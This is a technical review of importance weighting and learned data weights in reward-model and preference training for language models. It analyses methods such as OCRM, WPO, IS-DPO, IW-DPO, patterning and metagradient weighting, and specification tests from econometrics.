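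The experiments used 278,496 pairs. If rewards stay between −5 and 5, C is about 10, and with δ = 0.05 the second term is about 0.051 × W. A model that gives every response the same reward has a loss of 0.69, so even without the complexity term, the bound is uninformative once W exceeds about 13, which corresponds to a log-ratio of 2.6 nats. The bound is pessimistic because it depends on the largest weight rather than a typical one, but it shows why exact policy ratios are hard to use on text.

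Flattening the weights brings W close to 1 and makes the bound much tighter, but the bound then applies to the target implied by those weights, not to the new policy's responses.

### The retraining loop and a toy network

Ideally, developers would refit the reward model after every policy update, but this would be too expensive. OCRM instead works in rounds:

1. Fit a reward model to the original pairs with equal weights, and train the policy on it for 100,000 samples.
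2. Compute a weight for each original pair from the current policy and the original one, and refit the reward model to the same pairs with these weights.
3. Reset the optimiser and the value network (which predicts expected reward), then train the policy for another 100,000 samples.

Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated. The method needs no new responses or labels. For a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for standard training.

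Each new round also changes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy. Standard training keeps the original policy as the reference throughout. OCRM replaces it with the policy from the end of the previous round, on the grounds that the refitted reward model should be accurate there. This lets the policy move much further from its starting point.

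Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with a single prompt, where each response is a point in a square. The original policy draws points from a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, which is far too small to fit the true reward. According to the published formula, the sine terms in that reward have 54 peaks across the square.

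This experiment used policy ratios without flattening them. The first reward model was accurate on the original policy's points but became less accurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting with weights after every 200,000 samples made the model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds. The toy problem shows that accurate weights can help a severely misspecified reward model, although policy ratios are much less extreme in two dimensions than for text.

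### Results with language models

The language-model experiments used a gold model, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters that stands in for human annotators. It labelled the training pairs and evaluated the final policies. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The reinforcement-learning baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), except for the largest policy, which used a related algorithm called GRPO. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that beat the reference responses. DPO is direct preference optimisation, and WPO is a weighted version of it.

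| Task and policy | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
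| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two-round OCRM and 1.7 for three-round OCRM. The other rows come from single runs. In the summarisation experiments, PPO and three-round OCRM trained on the same number of samples, and two-round OCRM used a third fewer. OCRM beat standard reinforcement learning in every row, and its three-round gain of 10.7 points in the first row is several times any of these standard deviations.

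Unlike human labels, these labels contain no cycles or noise, because the response with the higher gold reward always won, however small the difference. Such preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so policy weights cannot reorder the responses if the reward model can score each one freely. The weights can improve the ranking here only if the smaller reward model cannot reproduce the gold model's ordering or the data are too limited to learn it.

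### Weights that are almost equal

Ackermann and colleagues both flattened the weights and used the relative form, with η = 0.001 and α = 0.9 in all the main language-model runs. By the published formula, the weight is

(w / (0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001,

where w is the exact policy ratio of the pair. The fraction inside the brackets never exceeds 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Small ratios have little effect either. The table shows the resulting weights, along with those for two other settings that they tested.

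| Log policy ratio of the pair | Main runs (η = 0.001, α = 0.9) | η = 0.01, α = 1 | η = 0.03, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.002 | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.990 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| −100 | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| −200 | 0.819 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Exact weighting would give almost no weight to a pair with a log-ratio of −100. In the main runs, where η = 0.001, such a pair counts only about 10 per cent less than one that both policies are equally likely to generate. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this η roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios on the chatbot task, where each response has 106 tokens. But a geometric mean over all 212 tokens in a pair would require an η of about 0.005, so the log-weights in the main runs are about a fifth as large as a geometric mean would give.

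Only the spread of the weights matters. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 50 nats across pairs, the weights in the main runs would vary by about 5 per cent. By the first-order limit from an earlier section, such weights change the predicted preference probabilities on training pairs by at most about 0.02 on average, even with a typical misfit of 0.4. The limit is only approximate for a neural network, and reinforcement learning can exploit small differences in reward. Still, weights this close to equal are unlikely to account for most of a 10-point gain.

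Ackermann and colleagues also compared several values of η with two rounds of training and one seed each. The last column of the table, which is not from their results, estimates the effective sample size for normally distributed log-ratios with the same standard deviation of 50 nats.

| η | α | Win rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 74.4% | over 99% of pairs |
| 0.001 | 1 | 74.3% | over 99% |
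| 0.003 | 1 | 70.0% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 74.3% | 78% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 72.2% | 11% |
| PPO, no second reward model | – | 64.4% | – |

They correctly emphasise that every setting beats PPO, but the win rate has no clear trend as the weights become more uneven. The lowest win rate, at η = 0.003, lies between two settings that both reached 74.3 per cent, which suggests random variation between runs. All the weighted runs also share the second reward model, the new KL reference and the resets, and any of these could produce a gain that doesn't depend on η. The most useful addition would be a row for η = 0, where the reward model is refitted with equal weights.

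The weights may also contain an error that strong flattening would hide. The original policy generated the training pairs at a sampling temperature of 1, but reinforcement learning sampled responses at 0.7. The reward model therefore scores responses from a more concentrated distribution than the policy's temperature-1 probabilities describe. Unless the numerator of the ratio is also computed at 0.7, the weights correct for the wrong distribution.

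### How much the KL reference explains

A further comparison on Pythia 1B, again with one seed, separates some of the changes that OCRM makes at once.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

The run with the new KL reference kept the original reward model, so it used no importance weights. It still gained 7.9 points over PPO, compared with 9 for two-round OCRM. The 1.1-point difference is well within the variation between seeds and combines the effects of the reset, the refitting and the weights. A third round of OCRM added 3.1 points, but the comparison includes only one result for the new KL reference, so it doesn't show how much of this gain the reference would produce without a new reward model.

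Refitting alone might help, because a second reward model fitted to the same pairs can make different mistakes. A policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would lose some of that advantage when the second replaced it. Ackermann and colleagues report no run that used an unweighted second reward model or shuffled the weights between pairs. Their closest comparison is RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on new responses from the current policy. It won 57.1 per cent of comparisons on the main Pythia 1B task, below PPO. However, it also replaces the gold labels with synthetic ones that favour the most common answer among ten samples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of refitting.

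The timing of the updates doesn't clearly support the weighting explanation either. More frequent refitting should keep the reward model closer to the current policy, but policies trained for longer between refits did better. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network is inaccurate for a while after each reset, which would put short rounds at a disadvantage. Their measurements of the network's error are consistent with this. If so, the resets make it hard to see any benefit from more up-to-date weights.

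The evidence for the complete procedure is stronger. Ordinary PPO improved with a weaker KL penalty but still did not match OCRM. On one seed, OCRM's win rate kept rising with more rounds, to 74.4 per cent after four and 74.9 per cent after five. OCRM also beat PPO when the preference data sets were smaller.

They repeated the summarisation experiment with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, both to label the pairs and to judge the policies. PPO won 57.0 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries, two-round OCRM 62.9 per cent and three-round OCRM 70.4 per cent. This shows that the gains don't depend on the original gold model. GPT-4.1 nano was given both summaries together, so its preferences need not follow a scalar reward. But these runs used the same near-equal weights, so they provide no separate evidence that weighting helps.

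### Weighting when the policy is the reward model

Direct preference optimisation treats the policy itself as a Bradley–Terry reward model. Let π be the policy in training and π_ref the policy from which it started. The reward of a response y is

β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where β controls how strongly the method discourages movement away from π_ref. Training applies the usual Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between the two rewards. The earlier results on weights therefore carry over, including the invariance under correct specification.

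The reward model and the target policy are now the same network, so a weight based on the current policy changes at every step. The weights can therefore also slow training, which fixed weights for a separate reward model would not do.

### WPO, which leaves out the source policy

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, weight each pair by π(a)π(b), its probability under the current policy. They imagine drawing pairs from that policy and keeping only those in the data set, where the label is known. Each kept pair would then appear in proportion to its weight.

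This reasoning is correct for a fixed list of pairs, but the list is a sample from the source policy, so leaving out the source probability gives too much weight to responses typical of that policy.

The weights used in practice are less extreme. Zhou and colleagues replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Two 100-token responses with average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1 per token then get weights of 0.61 and 0.37, whereas their full probabilities differ by a factor of e^50. This flattens the weights by raising each response's probability to the power 1/n, where n is its length in tokens.

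A further adjustment divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. Without the adjustment, prompts on which the policy is confident would get more weight. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 but an adjusted value of 1. The adjustment still uses only the current policy, so it doesn't correct for the source.

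Their main data set was UltraFeedback, with about 63,000 pairs generated by models other than the one in training, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The exact ratio would be hard to compute for such data. The table shows length-adjusted win rates, averaged over five seeds, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of instruction following. The mixed data combine the starting policy's responses with some from GPT-4 Turbo.

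| Model and training data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, other models' responses | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, other models' responses | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B, mixed responses | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed responses | 44.2% | 45.8% |

If WPO helps by correcting for the difference between policies, the benefit should be smaller when more responses come from the starting policy. That happened for Llama but not for Mistral. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, scores for models trained on other models' responses rose only from 7.36 to 7.37 for Mistral and from 8.10 to 8.14 for Llama.

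In the OCRM comparison, WPO raised DPO's win rate from 43.7 to 47.0 per cent on the Pythia 1B summaries. Ackermann and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but WPO was ahead in three of the six settings and behind in the other three. They knew the source policy, so they could have tested the exact ratio in DPO too, but they report no such run. WPO's gains show that reducing the influence of responses that are improbable under the policy can help, but not that the correct ratio would help more.

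### IS-DPO, which uses the full ratio

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use the ratio for both responses:

w = π(a)π(b) / (π_ref(a)π_ref(b)).

They call the general method IS-DAAs and its version for direct preference optimisation IS-DPO. Their argument concerns regularisation rather than misspecification. When the policy is close to π_ref, the DPO loss contains a term proportional to the squared reward difference. On pairs from the current policy, the gradient of that term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence from π_ref, so the term keeps the policy from drifting. On old pairs, the two gradients stop pointing in the same direction as the policy moves, and the weights are meant to realign them.

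The weight and the reward difference both depend on the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the chosen and rejected responses. If these are u and v, the reward difference is β(u − v) and the weight is e^(u+v). Suppose training leaves the chosen response's probability unchanged and lowers the rejected one's until the reward difference is 1. With β = 0.1, the rejected response's log-probability must fall by 10 nats, which lowers the pair's weight from 1 to 0.00005. With β = 0.01, it must fall by 100 nats, and the weight is effectively zero. If training instead raised the chosen response's log-probability by as much as it lowered the rejected one's, the weight would stay at 1.

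Nguyen and colleagues report that the average ratio falls during training, so fewer pairs influence the policy, and they describe this as a form of early stopping. The falling average is also a sign that the weights no longer represent the new policy well. Exact weights average 1 over fresh pairs from π_ref, however far the policy has moved. An average well below 1 on the training pairs means that the data contain too few of the responses the policy now favours, and reweighting the existing pairs cannot supply them.

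They also clip the weights to control the variance. The text describes a maximum value, but the published formula takes the larger of the ratio and the threshold, which would set a minimum. This is probably a misprint. With a cap, the best threshold on the summarisation task was e (about 2.7), which gave a win rate of about 92 per cent.

The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On summaries, with a gold model as judge and a weak KL constraint (β = 0.01), most of the other methods reached their best result after 30 to 40 per cent of the training data and then got worse. IS-DPO stayed closer to its starting point and did not decline over two epochs. On Anthropic's HH data, with three seeds and a GPT-4 model as judge, IS-DPO won 74.0 per cent of comparisons with the preferred responses and DPO won 71.1 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scored 6.33 per cent, DPO 5.81 per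 cent and χ-PO, another regularised method, 6.85 per cent.

The denominator is also wrong in the HH and UltraFeedback experiments. Other models generated those responses, but the formula divides by their probability under π_ref, which the researchers fine-tuned themselves. As described earlier, this error comes from using a single policy in place of the true source.

The comparison between IS-DPO and DPO provides better evidence about uneven weights than the OCRM runs, because the two methods differ only in the weighting. It still doesn't separate the benefit of targeting the right responses from the benefit of stopping early. A rule that down-weighted pairs the model had already fitted, without using policy ratios, might work just as well.

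### IW-DPO, which estimates the ratio from losses and rewards

Sometimes the annotators or prompts change along with the responses. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, address all three kinds of change with a method called IW-DPO. Its target weight is the ratio of joint probabilities

p_target(x, a, b, label) / p_source(x, a, b, label).

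This weight can correctly depend on the label, because the target annotators may have different preferences from the source annotators. If the source annotators prefer A half the time and the target annotators prefer A 80 per cent of the time, A's wins need four times the weight of B's wins. The weighted fit then gives A the correct win probability of 0.8.

Estimating a joint ratio over long texts would be very difficult, so Lodkaew and colleagues first reduce each pair to one or two numbers computed from the current policy. One version uses the pair's DPO loss, and the other uses the rewards of its two responses. The method then estimates the density ratio of these numbers between the training pairs and a small validation set from the target distribution. Pairs with the same numbers get the same weight, even if their content is very different.

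The loss-based version can introduce a label-dependent error when only the responses have changed. Suppose that, among pairs whose rewards differ by 2, the model agrees with the label on 95 per cent of the training pairs it has memorised but 88 per cent of the validation pairs. The estimated weight is then proportional to 0.88/0.95, or 0.93, when they agree and to 0.12/0.05, or 2.4, when they don't. These weights lower the target for the reward difference by about 0.95, which may reduce overfitting but is unrelated to any difference between the policies.

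The reward-based version has the opposite limitation. As published, it can't detect a change that affects only the annotators' choices, because its two numbers don't include the label.

Lodkaew and colleagues tested three shifts: from helpful responses, some of them harmful, to harmless ones only; from science and science-fiction prompts to science alone; and from a mixture of American and Indian cultural preferences to Indian ones. Their method improved the win rate by about 4 per cent overall compared with DPO. The improvement was smaller in the cultural experiment, where the labels changed, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. The choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference.

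Weighting is easier in these experiments than when correcting for a new policy, because the training data already include pairs from the target distribution. If a share s of the training pairs comes from that distribution, no exact weight can exceed 1/s. When half the pairs come from it, exact weights are at most 2, and the main task is to identify the other pairs and reduce their influence.

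## Experiments that learn a weight for each preference pair

The language-model runs with OCRM gave every pair almost the same weight, so they cannot show how a reward model responds to uneven weights. Two studies from 2026 used much more uneven weights, and their reward models changed substantially. Both studies raised or lowered each training pair's weight according to its estimated effect on performance on a separate set of labelled comparisons, rather than computing a policy ratio.

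### How patterning turns a benchmark into weights

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct as a reward model on 74,508 pairs from a Skywork data set, then tried to remove its preference for long and heavily formatted responses. They measured this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the same style as the incorrect one in the Normal split, and the less elaborate style in the Hard split. Ordinary training gave 87.6 per cent accuracy on Easy but 42.4 per cent on Hard, worse than guessing.

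The method, called patterning, starts by estimating each pair's susceptibilities, which predict how the benchmark losses would respond if that pair counted for more. Wang and colleagues take the trained model and sample parameter settings near it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent with added random noise. Settings with a low training loss come up more often, and a penalty keeps them close to the trained model. At each sampled setting, they record the losses on the training pairs and on each benchmark split. The susceptibility of split i to pair j is

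χ_ij = −Cov(loss on split i, loss on pair j − average training loss).

If the Hard loss tends to be low at parameter settings where the loss on pair j is low, their covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving the pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss. If the sampled parameters followed a normal distribution and the losses were roughly linear in them, this covariance would be proportional to the shift predicted by the earlier first-order formula. Sampling avoids inverting the Hessian of a 9-billion-parameter network, but it took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

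The next step inverts these estimates. The developer chooses a target change for each loss, here +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, and computes

weight of pair j = 1 + α (χ⁺ · target)_j.

The pseudo-inverse of χ, written χ⁺, gives the smallest weight changes that would produce the target if the losses responded linearly, and α scales those changes. Apart from a correction for correlations between the splits, each pair's score is twice its Easy susceptibility, minus its Normal susceptibility, minus twice its Hard susceptibility. Wang and Murfet (2026) had introduced the method in *Patterning* on small models. In a language model with 3 million parameters, reweighting tokens sped up or delayed the formation of a known circuit.

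With the chosen α of 250, the linear formula predicts that the Hard loss will fall by about 2. The loss cannot be negative, so it cannot fall that far if it starts below 2, and even a model that gives every response the same reward has a loss of only 0.69. The formula therefore gives only the direction in which to change the weights, and Wang and colleagues found a useful α by trying several values.

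The resulting weights have a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, so the effective sample size is about three-quarters of the number of pairs. About 5 per cent of the weights are negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the label and used the weight's absolute value, so their experiment also reversed nearly 4,000 labels. Swapping the label often has a stronger effect than the negative weight would, because it multiplies the gradient by e^m, where m is the pair's margin under the original label. For a margin of 3, the factor is about 20.

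### A gain on Hard and an equal loss on Easy

Wang and colleagues then retrained the reward model from scratch for one epoch, with and without the weights. The table shows mean accuracy over five seeds, with RewardBench 2 in the last column. The second set of weights came from a more detailed target, which had a separate loss for each combination of five subject areas and three splits.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
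|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, and overall accuracy changed by −0.4 ± 0.4 points. The weights therefore reduced the model's reliance on style without making it better at recognising correct answers. The bias towards elaborate styles practically disappeared on chat prompts, where accuracy was 65.5 per cent on Easy and 65.9 per cent on Hard, but it hardly changed on code.

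The largest side effect was on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. Easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs, under 3 per cent of the total, in which annotators had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27 per cent of them. Resetting their weights to 1 raised the accuracy to 83.0 per cent without losing the gain on Hard. Some of the 31-point increase on these prompts came from restoring about 580 labels.

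Part of the improvement on Hard is improvement on the measure used to define the weights. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the target and α. They also tested a simpler rule that lowered a pair's weight when the chosen response was longer. This rule raised Hard accuracy to 72.0 per cent but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3 per cent and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. The result comes from a single run, and the rule was a much stronger intervention. The published formula gives weights from about −1.5 to 3.4 for the pairs it changed, so a milder length rule might compare better.

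### Differentiating through a training run

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn weights by gradient descent in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. This requires the metagradient, which is the derivative of a target loss, measured after training, with respect to the weight of each training pair.

For a single training step, the calculation is short. If θ₁ = θ₀ − η Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ₀), where ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i and η the learning rate, then the derivative of the target loss L′(θ₁) with respect to wᵢ is

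−η ∇L′(θ₁) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ₀).

A pair gains weight if a step that lowers its own loss would also lower the target loss. Over many steps, the derivative of the target loss with respect to the pair's weight must also include how an early change affects every later gradient. Computing it requires going through the model's states in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much memory. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY, which saves a few states and recreates the rest by rerunning training exactly as before. For a run of T steps, it stores on the order of k log_k T states and takes about T log_k T additional steps. With T = 1,000 and k = 10, that is about 30 stored states and 3,000 extra steps.

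Driss and colleagues usually divide one epoch into ten segments and update the weights after each. They then restart the model from its initial parameters and repeat the epoch with the new weights. Looking only one step ahead takes less computation, but they found that very short segments gave much worse results.

They also tried computing each weight with a formula, log(1 + exp(a · φ + b)), instead of learning it individually. The vector φ contains embeddings of the prompt and the two responses from a fixed text-embedding model, and training adjusts only a and b. This parametric version has 4,609 parameters regardless of the number of pairs, and it can assign weights to pairs that weren't used to learn a and b.

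### Results on specialised and noisy data

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The target was 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and programming (STEM), with labels from specialist annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness. On a test set of the same size, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that discarded pairs instead of weighting them. The loss with learned weights was 15 per cent lower than with unweighted training, which implies an unweighted loss of about 0.68, only slightly better than giving every response the same reward.

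Weighted and unweighted models used matching random seeds, the same learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the same 100 held-out pairs for early stopping. Learning the weights took several epochs, but each epoch restarted from the initial parameters, so the weighted model did not benefit from longer training. It did, however, benefit from the labels of the STEM target pairs, which the unweighted model never used. Driss and colleagues divided a fixed number of STEM pairs between learning the weights and training the model, and got the best results when they reserved 250 for the weights and trained on the rest.

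A lower loss can come from better-scaled rewards as well as better rankings, but learned weights also improved a ranking measure. Driss and colleagues ranked chatbots by the average reward of their responses and compared this ranking with one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.541 with equal weights and 0.625 with weights learned to maximise that correlation.

Many of the improvements came from data with unreliable labels. The weights of 10,000 training examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity fell during learning. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash relabelled human comparisons and agreed with the original labels 68 per cent of the time. Adding 110,000 of these synthetic labels to 45,000 human ones didn't improve on human data alone when all pairs had equal weight, but it did with learned weights.

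The method can also overfit its target data. When the target was a set of 3,000 expert-level comparisons, the first few weight updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it in several runs. The method uses only these 3,000 pairs to learn a separate weight for each of up to 155,577 training pairs, so overfitting is unsurprising.

### Whether the weights still act

Both studies trained each reward model for one epoch, or about 1,200 steps, and the weights clearly affected the result. Neither reports a run with the learned weights shuffled among the pairs. That control matters less here than for OCRM, whose weighted runs differed from PPO in ways besides the weighting. Random uneven weights would mainly add variance and would be unlikely to move five patterning runs by 14 points in the intended direction.

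These results support the earlier inference that one epoch is too short for the effects of weights to fade. Some of the effects would last however long training continued, though, because Patterning reverses labels and the individual weights of Driss and colleagues can fall to zero, which removes pairs. The parametric weights are cleaner evidence because they are always positive. On 45,000 human pairs with up to 2,000 STEM pairs added, they achieved about the same test loss as the individual weights.

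### Why these are not tests of density-ratio errors

A correct policy ratio does not depend on the label, so with unlimited data, weighting by it does not change the fit of a well-specified model. The learned weights are assigned to labeled pairs, so they can depend on the label and change the fit even when the model is well specified.

In patterning, a pair's weight depends on which response won. Swapping the label multiplies the pair's gradient by −e^m and, to first order, multiplies the difference between its weight and 1 by the same factor. Suppose the model correctly gives A a win probability of 0.8, so e^m = 4, and patterning assigns a weight of 1.1 when A wins. If B had won, the weight would have been 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. The pair's average weight is still 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, but the fitted probability that A wins rises from 0.8 to 0.88.

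The same cancellation occurs for every pair in a well-specified model, so small patterning weights change its rewards only through the labels. In a misspecified model, the average weight can differ from 1 by an amount proportional to the misfit.

Such weights can help when labels are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, learned weights can exactly undo label noise in direct preference optimisation. For example, if annotators prefer A with probability 0.7 but 20 per cent of labels are flipped at random, A wins only 62 per cent of the recorded comparisons. Giving A's wins 1.43 times the weight of B's restores the fitted probability to 0.7. A policy ratio could not make this correction, and a reward model's need for it does not come from an error in its policy ratios.

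Learned weights don't necessarily reflect label quality, however. Patterning reduced the average weight of a group of 22,624 pairs whose labels looked sound to Wang and colleagues, because training on them improved Easy accuracy more than Hard accuracy and the goal was to lower Easy accuracy.

Even when all the labels are correct, the weights that minimise a target loss can differ from the density ratio. Driss and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression that has two informative features and many weak ones. The two informative features are independent in both the source and the target, but the second varies much less in the target. Their proof compares training on all the source data with training only on examples in which these two features have the same sign. The selected examples are no more typical of the target than the discarded ones. Selecting them still helps because the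 weak features act like an L2 penalty, which biases the fit, and the selection moves this bias into the second feature, which hardly varies in the target. If both features varied equally in the target, no selection of that size would beat training on all the data.

Their other two theorems concern biased and corrupted labels. In all three, the weights are 0 or 1 and the model has enough parameters to fit every remaining example exactly, so changing one positive weight to another would make no difference. The theorems show the value of discarding the right examples, not of weighting the rest precisely.

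### Transfer between models and tolerance for imprecise weights

Wang and colleagues reused the weights computed on Gemma 2 9B to train three other models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to equal weights, in percentage points, for the three-loss target. The ranges are standard errors over five seeds.

| Model trained | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
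| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 ± 1.4 | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −0.4 ± 0.4 | −1.4 ± 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 ± 2.3 | +16.0 ± 1.0 | −1.0 ± 0.5 | −3.2 ± 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 ± 1.2 | +13.6 ± 0.8 | −1.2 ± 0.3 | −2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 ± 1.1 | +2.8 ± 1.6 | +0.1 ± 0.3 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |

The effect on the other Gemma models was about as large as on the original. On Llama it was much smaller and less than two standard errors from zero. Driss and colleagues likewise learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them unchanged for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Test loss improved at every size.

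Transferred weights are imprecise because each model would have its own susceptibilities or metagradients. They are also noisy, because Patterning estimated its covariances from 400 draws, which would give a correlation a standard error of about 0.05 even if the draws were independent. The parametric weights are coarse, but in the chatbot-ranking experiment, a formula learned on 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the rank correlation from 0.648 to 0.915, compared with 0.925 for individual weights. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from broad differences between kinds of pair, which approximate weights can capture.

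This tolerance probably does not extend to every kind of error. Neither group reports how far the weights would have differed if recomputed for each larger model, so the size of the imprecision is unknown. The patterning weights also have a modest spread. Even if all of it were noise, it would reduce the effective sample size by only about a quarter, whereas noise in policy ratios for long responses can remove almost all of it. The experiment with refusals shows that a consistent change to a small group of similar pairs can have a large effect. Small, scattered errors in policy ratios may do as little harm as transferring weights from one Gemma model to another, but ratios that are consistently too low for a particular kind of response could do much more.

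## How to test whether weight errors matter in a given reward model

A developer can test whether weight errors matter for a particular reward model by fitting it with different weights and comparing the results. Econometricians and survey statisticians have formal tests that work this way, though researchers rarely run them, according to the review *Are Survey Weights Needed?* (2016). The tests suit models with few parameters, but the same reasoning applies to large networks.

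### Tests that compare two fits

If a Bradley–Terry model is well-specified and its weights ignore the label, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same parameters, so they should differ only by sampling noise. A larger difference is evidence of misspecification. Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, turned comparisons of this kind into a general test. With θ̂_u for the unweighted estimate, θ̂_w for the weighted one and V for their variances, the statistic is

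T = (θ̂_w − θ̂_u)ᵀ [V(θ̂_w) − V(θ̂_u)]⁻¹ (θ̂_w − θ̂_u).

In a well-specified model with enough data, T follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters.

The two estimates use the same labels, so the variance of their difference normally includes a covariance term. Hausman showed that this variance reduces to V(θ̂_w) − V(θ̂_u) when the unweighted estimate is as precise as possible, which it is under correct specification. The most precise estimate must be uncorrelated with the difference between the two, because otherwise adding some multiple of that difference would make it more precise.

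In the earlier model with a single list bonus, suppose the source has equal numbers of instruction and casual prompts and the target has an 80:20 mix. The weighted fit converges to a probability of 0.74 and the unweighted fit to 0.65. If the model were well-specified, their variances with 100 pairs would be about 0.0031 and 0.0023. When both fits are at their limiting values, T is 0.09² / 0.00082, or 9.9, well above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84.

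A low T can mean that the fits agree or that the test lacks power. Hausman recommends looking at the standard error of the difference to tell which. If the two fits in this example differed by 0.01, the test would need about 6,400 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With a million pairs, it would usually detect a difference of 0.001, which is too small to matter.

The variance formula can also mislead. The sandwich variances from an earlier section remain valid under misspecification, but subtracting one from the other no longer gives the variance of the difference between the two estimates. In the example, subtracting them gives T = 124, while computing the variance of the difference directly gives T = 10.6. The R package svytest may illustrate the same problem with data on household spending, where its test statistic is 15.3 with ordinary variances and 62,288 with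 robust ones. The encyclopedia article *Hausman Tests* notes that the approach extends to cases where neither estimate is efficient. In those cases, a developer can estimate the variance of the difference by refitting both models to resampled data.

### Related tests

DuMouchel and Duncan (1981), in *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples*, found a simpler way to run the comparison for linear regression. They add each predictor multiplied by the weight as a new predictor, then test whether the new coefficients are all zero, which is equivalent to testing whether the weighted and unweighted fits agree. The documentation for *wgttest*, the R function for this test in the jtools package, cites a 1989 validation for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. For a linear reward, the new predictors would be the feature differences multiplied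 by the pair's weight.

DuMouchel and Duncan applied the test to data on the education of 658 young adults, with weights from 1 to 83. Their first model gave a p-value of 0.056. The coefficients that differed most between the weighted and unweighted fits suggested that the model lacked some interactions, including one between race and local unemployment. After they added these terms, the p-value rose to 0.494 and they kept the unweighted fit. The final p-value is not an independent check, because they chose the terms using the same data. But the example shows that a difference between the fits can help improve the model as well as choose the weights.

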